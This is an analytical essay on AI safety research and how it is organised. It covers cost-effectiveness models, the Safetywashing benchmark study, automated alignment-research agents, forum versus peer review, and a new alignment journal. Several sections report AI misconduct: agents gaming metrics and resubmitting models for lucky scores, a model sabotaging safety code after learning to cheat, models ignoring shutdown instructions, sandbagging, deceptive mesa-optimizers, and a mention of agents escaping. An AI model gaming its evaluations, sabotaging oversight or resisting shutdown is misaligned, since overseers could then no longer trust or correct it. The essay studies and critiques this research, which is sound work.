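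The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers who would otherwise spend their careers on topics irrelevant to safety. Each shifts 1% of their research to adversarial robustness for 60 years. That comes to 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, or 600 per $1m.

For real programmes, the modellers added one factor at a time. The NeurIPS workshop scored 3,100 QARYs per $1m on costs and attendance alone. Giving more weight to its many professors raised this to 6,500, and weighting by topic raised it to 47,000. Allowing for ageing, departures from AI and the lower value of later work reduced it to 3,300.

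| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

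On these numbers, a party at a conference is over 800 times as cost-effective as funding a doctorate. That ratio is suspiciously high, and the workshop's estimate shows why. Nearly all of the workshop's value comes from a small, lasting change in what people work on afterwards. The modellers put this change at roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1 and trojans are 10, which is equivalent to one participant in every 100 to 200 switching from an irrelevant topic to trojans. The workshop beats funding a scientist by a factor of 19, so its lead would vanish if the true change were about a twentieth as large, or one participant in 2,000 to 4,000. A workshop with a few hundred participants would then probably produce no such switches, rather than the handful implied by the estimate.

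Nobody had measured the shift. The modellers instead asked practitioners what they believed about it, admitted that this method was not robust, and recommended comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of a control group.

The comparison is also unfair to doctorates. The model counts a workshop's effects over whole careers but stops counting a PhD student's work when the funding ends, although students are trained largely for the work they do afterwards. The modellers partly offset this by assuming that the funded scientist and student are ten times as able as average. The Center did not fully endorse the numbers, and the modellers called most of their assumptions first-pass guesses.

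The topic weights matter even more. A hypothetical prize for making AI systems averse to power would score 9,900, against 390 for the trojan prize, mainly because the Center rated the topic ten times as relevant. Someone who agrees with Soares that most such work misses the hard part would set nearly all the weights close to zero, which would make every programme in the table look like a waste of money. People who already share the Center's priorities can use the model to choose between programmes, but it doesn't test whether those priorities are right.

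### Capabilities externalities

The QARY formula also has no term for capabilities externalities, the general gains in AI ability that safety research can cause. In their fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated this problem using the example of anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their plot showed that image models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, also tended to detect anomalies better.

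A researcher can therefore appear to improve safety on this test by building a better image recogniser, which moves a model up along the trend line. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to count only methods that put a model above the line, where it detects anomalies better than models of its accuracy normally do. On the trend line, even a model with perfect recognition would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%.

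Hendrycks and Woodside similarly divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs, a calibrated model is as confident as it should be, and an honest model reports what it believes. They classed calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. A model that learns more chemistry, for example, will give more true answers without becoming more honest.

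### The safetywashing test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extended the trend-line idea to language models. Their title is a word for presenting an advance in general capabilities as an advance in safety. Most of the team, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects.
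2. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This sum is the capabilities score. It captures about 71% of the variation between models, and it ran from 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.
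4. They ranked the models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, turning the benchmark round where necessary so that higher meant safer. Then they computed the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability benchmarks is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

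| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
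| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped to create, was among the worst, so the results don't look rigged in the Center's favour.

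Calibration is the clearest example of how a safety measure can go wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the sum of two quantities: how far a model's confidence departs from its real success rate, and how uncertain its answers are even when its confidence is right. Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The first quantity is zero for both. The second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for one and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other. The more accurate model gets the better (lower) score, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

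### What a correlation can show

A high correlation means that a developer can expect a better score from a bigger model without doing any safety work. The property may still be important, and researchers may still be able to improve it separately. A researcher who holds the model fixed and raises its TruthfulQA score may well have found something useful. Ren and colleagues considered this defence and replied that norms of controlling for capability tend to erode. Early work on image models' robustness, for example, used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues added that if a safety property does improve with scale, researchers should be glad and move on to one that doesn't.

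A low correlation proves even less, as they acknowledged, because a benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. WMDP has a large negative correlation because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. It measures capability about as closely as ETHICS does, and it resists safetywashing only because bigger models score worse.

The sample is also a limitation because it ranged from very small models to fairly large ones, and a range that wide tends to produce strong correlations. Among frontier models of similar ability, the same benchmark might separate careful developers from careless ones.

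The broadest conclusion in *Safetywashing* goes well beyond its data. Ren and colleagues called alignment theory, the tradition that reasons from large future risks down to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding ML safety research. Their evidence on alignment came from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which both measure whether people like a model's answers. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think pleasing users is alignment, so finding that these benchmarks track capability isn't evidence against their view. If anything, it supports Soares's complaint that researchers measure something convenient and call it alignment. The paper does show that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are independent of capability, which is a good reason to test them.

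Later studies partly support this worry but also revise it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks to test whether those with the same label rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. This may reflect real variety within a concept such as bias rather than bad design. Still, a developer that wants to look safe can choose a benchmark on which its model does well, without making the model more capable.

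AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, and an agent may avoid harm because it is careful or because it is incompetent. It is hard to tell which without also measuring its ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and classed 24 as "safety-only". In several of the 40, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, which fits the gap Ren and colleagues saw between ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI, a test of behaviour. There were also early signs that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found almost no relation, across its full set of models, between completing few harmful tasks and being good at recognising harmless behaviour. The result was unstable in small sets, so capabilities correlations based on a dozen models should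 be treated with caution.

### When AI agents do the measurable work

AI agents can also work against benchmarks without supervision, a use Hendrycks did not stress in 2021. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on three to five benchmarks and shared the results, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and rejected methods that damaged general ability. This is the fixed-model comparison that Ren and colleagues thought was too easy to abandon, but here software enforced it.

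The best methods worked on all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Unlike the humans, the agents could also test and revise, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore declined to call it a direct comparison.

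The agents' lower cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting hardware, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. In an earlier experiment on using weak models to train stronger ones, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported closing 97% of a measured performance gap for about $18,000.

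This badly weakens the case for recruiting thousands of people to find better methods for problems that already have good benchmarks. Such problems suit AI agents for the same reasons they suited a large field of human researchers. Most entries to a contest like the trojan detection prize would now be written with AI help. The later decades of a converted researcher's career, which the QARY model already discounted heavily, now look even less valuable.

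The agents still depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature review they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. They also needed several benchmarks for each failure, since methods they tuned on only one did not generalise. Safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results, so someone has to work out which ones measure what they are meant to. On this evidence, a prize for new benchmarks, such as SafeBench, has remained more useful than a prize for new methods.

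Checking the agents takes skill as well. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that, on questions with no agreed metric, automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent intends to deceive them. There is still a case for recruiting many people to AI safety, but they would need to be good at designing tests and judging arguments that tests cannot settle.

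## Forum research, peer review and quality control

The case for forum research is strongest on questions whose answers no test can score. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and hold a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but how could its makers train it to tell them so, rather than what they would conclude from what the camera shows? They can't simply reward true answers, because in the cases that matter they don't know which answers are true.

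The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, published this puzzle online in December 2021. Christiano had experience with ordinary machine learning. The Alignment Journal, a new publication that he advises, credits him with originating reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But the Center worked on the diamond problem without experiments. One researcher would propose a way to train the AI, another would describe a situation in which that method would lead the AI to lie, and the first would try again. The Center then offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, though nobody solved the problem.

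An ML conference would have had trouble judging a report with no theorem, experiment or score, but on a forum anyone who could think of a counterexample could criticise it. Forums are also quick, and the Alignment Forum's founders expected online discussion to be faster and fuller than discussion in a journal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world.

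Speed matters a lot to Apollo, because it tests new models and its results go out of date when the next model appears. It matters less to theorists like Christiano, whose diamond problem could have waited three months for review. For theory, the better argument against traditional peer review is that few referees know the subject. The Alignment Journal's founders make this complaint about traditional journals, and add that ML conferences favour short-term gains in capability over understanding. They were arguing for a new journal, so they had a reason to stress the faults of existing venues.

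The same founders also criticize forums, where they think only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. Nobody on a forum has to find a reader for a dull post, as an editor does for a dull paper, so an error in the post can go uncorrected for years.

### Why researchers stayed away from conferences

In *Publish or perish* (2023), the Montreal professor David Krueger recounts several conversations with safety researchers outside universities. They gave three reasons for not submitting to ML venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy. They didn't give the good reason, which is that reviewers wouldn't understand the work.

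Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can follow. He also offered a cynical explanation for not publishing, which is that it creates a "moat". Newcomers have to approach the people already working on a topic, and nobody more skilled comes along to show that the work is poor.

Several readers of *Publish or perish* disagreed. One pointed out that forum posts are free and easy to read, so they do little to keep outsiders out. Another, who studies the brain for clues about alignment, thought that writing for ML conferences could halve the research and informal exchange that some people manage, or do worse if it changed which problems they chose. A former neuroscientist wanted other sciences to copy the forums, arguing that experts discuss blog posts in public but journal articles in private.

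The best reply on Krueger's side was that the author does the work of writing a paper while other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. That is a good reason for funders to pay for the writing, but a weaker reason to demand a conference paper from everyone, since a clearly written preprint would provide much of the same benefit.

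### A small community checking its own work

Outside critics think the problem extends beyond writing habits. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people drawn together by effective altruism and existential risk as a single "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how the community sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize contests. The Center for AI Safety also writes papers and runs prize contests, so this critique applies to Hendrycks's programme as well as the forums.

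A close community can still be right, so criticism is more useful when it names particular mistakes, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) does. In it, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues reviewed research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its makers don't want. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and take the danger seriously. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took it as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions, analysed them systematically and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without knowing it.

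Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for the same reliance on striking anecdotes, and for missing controls, vague theory and exaggerated language. In one widely cited study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, as would any model that merely follows instructions. In other experiments, models received one instruction to finish a task and another to shut down, and sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might also waver, and that people would not consider this a threat to humanity.

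They also wrote that a small, overlapping set of authors produced most of these papers and that, as far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet gone through formal peer review. (Their own critique first appeared as a preprint.) Competent referees notice missing controls, so this is probably the best evidence against skipping review. Since OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, it has been hard to argue that such behaviour occurs only in contrived stories. But the earlier experiments still lack the controls that researchers need to find out how often models scheme, and why.

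*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a different problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two groups came to study language models separately. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) started around 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. The "mechanistic interpretability" community began with image models, where its approach was new, and moved to language around 2021. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would advance AI capabilities.

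NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools. Activation patching, for instance, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. One popular guide traced it to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. People who rediscover a method can also repeat old mistakes. NLP researchers had already learned, for example, that in badly designed experiments their probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

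One of the complaints was about a paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found the NLP workshop, welcomed it as important but said that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. So even a researcher firmly committed to academic ML can miss the literature of a neighboring field. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that the forum community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and by 2024 the two groups were sharing workshops and speakers.

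### The record of peer review

Moving to conferences would not by itself end the insularity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. Ethics researchers kept to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers did. The split may be less sharp than the 83% figure suggests, because Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers by keywords, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

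Conference reviewing is also erratic. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and according to Transformer so many now hand the job to ChatGPT that one leading conference published a statement condemning the practice. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped its single yearly deadline in October partly because assigning every reviewer at once meant choosing people who were available rather than expert.

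Peer review also does not guarantee a careful argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but papers that cite such checks are probably uncommon. Some critics doubt that computer science venues are independent at all. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's argument that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what those venues can publish.

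All this is a strong reason not to treat conference acceptance as proof of quality, but a weaker reason to reject peer review itself. The NeurIPS experiment measured whether committees agree on which papers to accept, and two referees who disagree about that may still both notice that a study has no control group.

### From mesa-optimization to a coin

The two systems can also work in sequence, as they did with mesa-optimization. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum and as a preprint. They pointed out that training, which is a search for a model that scores well, might find a model that also searches, comparing possible plans against an internal goal. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its goal might differ from the one its makers rewarded, because any goal that led to the same behaviour in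 training would score equally well. In the worst case, the model would understand that it was in training and behave as its makers wanted until it could safely stop.

Forum writers distinguished an AI that goes wrong because people rewarded the wrong thing from one that goes wrong even though they rewarded the right thing, a distinction ML researchers had mostly lacked. One of the experiments also came from the forum, in a 2019 post where Matthew Barnett proposed training an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys are scarce, then testing whether it hoards keys when they are plentiful.

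Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, including Krueger, posted early results on the Alignment Forum in 2021 and published *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at a leading ML conference in 2022. In their best-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but was using them for something other than reaching the coin. The researchers also varied the training, and found that the failure became much rarer if even a few per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Without that comparison, the result would have been suggestive but harder for other people to build on.

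But the experiment tested a weaker claim than the one made on the forum. Nobody showed that the agent was searching through plans or had a goal in any rich sense. It may simply have learned to go right, and it certainly wasn't deceiving anyone. An ML researcher could reasonably classify the result as a spurious correlation, a problem the field had studied for years, and miss the part that worried Hubinger.

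Researchers have since found some of the missing parts separately. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues, again including Krueger, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan, but they found plans represented inside it, and when they altered those plans, its moves changed to match. This is close to the learned search described in the 2019 posts, although this agent was planning for the goal its makers wanted. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The 2019 posts don't obviously predict this, so both the theory and the experiments were needed.

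### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to give conceptual work the kind of scrutiny that Langosco's experiments got. It opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, in *The Alignment Journal*). Its home page then showed a paper under review on whether people can safely delegate the approval of AI agents' actions to other AI agents. The journal does not seem to have published anything yet.

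Its eight senior editors decide what to publish, and seven advisers help with strategy. The editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical alignment researcher formerly at MIRI. The advisers include Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman. For a group of fifteen, the board represents universities, companies and forum research well. The funding is less varied and comes mainly from two philanthropic funds that specialise in this kind of work.

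The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. Under one schedule it suggested before opening, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, with that sum doubled for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report came in ahead of a four-week deadline. Writing the published summary would earn another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. Some of the people best placed to review, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, usually can't accept payment.

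The summary is the more interesting experiment. A reviewer writes it for readers, including any weaknesses they found, and it appears with the paper. Authors who can't accept it may withdraw. The founders tried this at a 2025 conference and had little trouble. One paper there addressed a conjecture from Christiano's Center about when a neural network's surprising behaviour must have an explanation. The reviewer called the paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. NLP researchers would have liked to see similar assessments published with much interpretability work.

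Hendrycks wanted safety to have the institutions of an academic field. The Alignment Journal is one, but it would reject most of what his programme produced. It rejects benchmark papers without review, along with attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. That would rule out HarmBench and the winners of SafeBench. The journal asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". It also declines tests of models' abilities or tendencies without a theoretical advance, which would exclude some of the scheming studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

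The editors will still have to decide which arguments are worth publishing, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that experts will often disagree about that. Paying referees may make them more careful, but a good paper can still be assigned to an unsuitable referee, and readers can't learn the reasons for a decision from an acceptance or rejection alone. A published summary at least lets them see what concerned the referee, even if they think it was the wrong concern.
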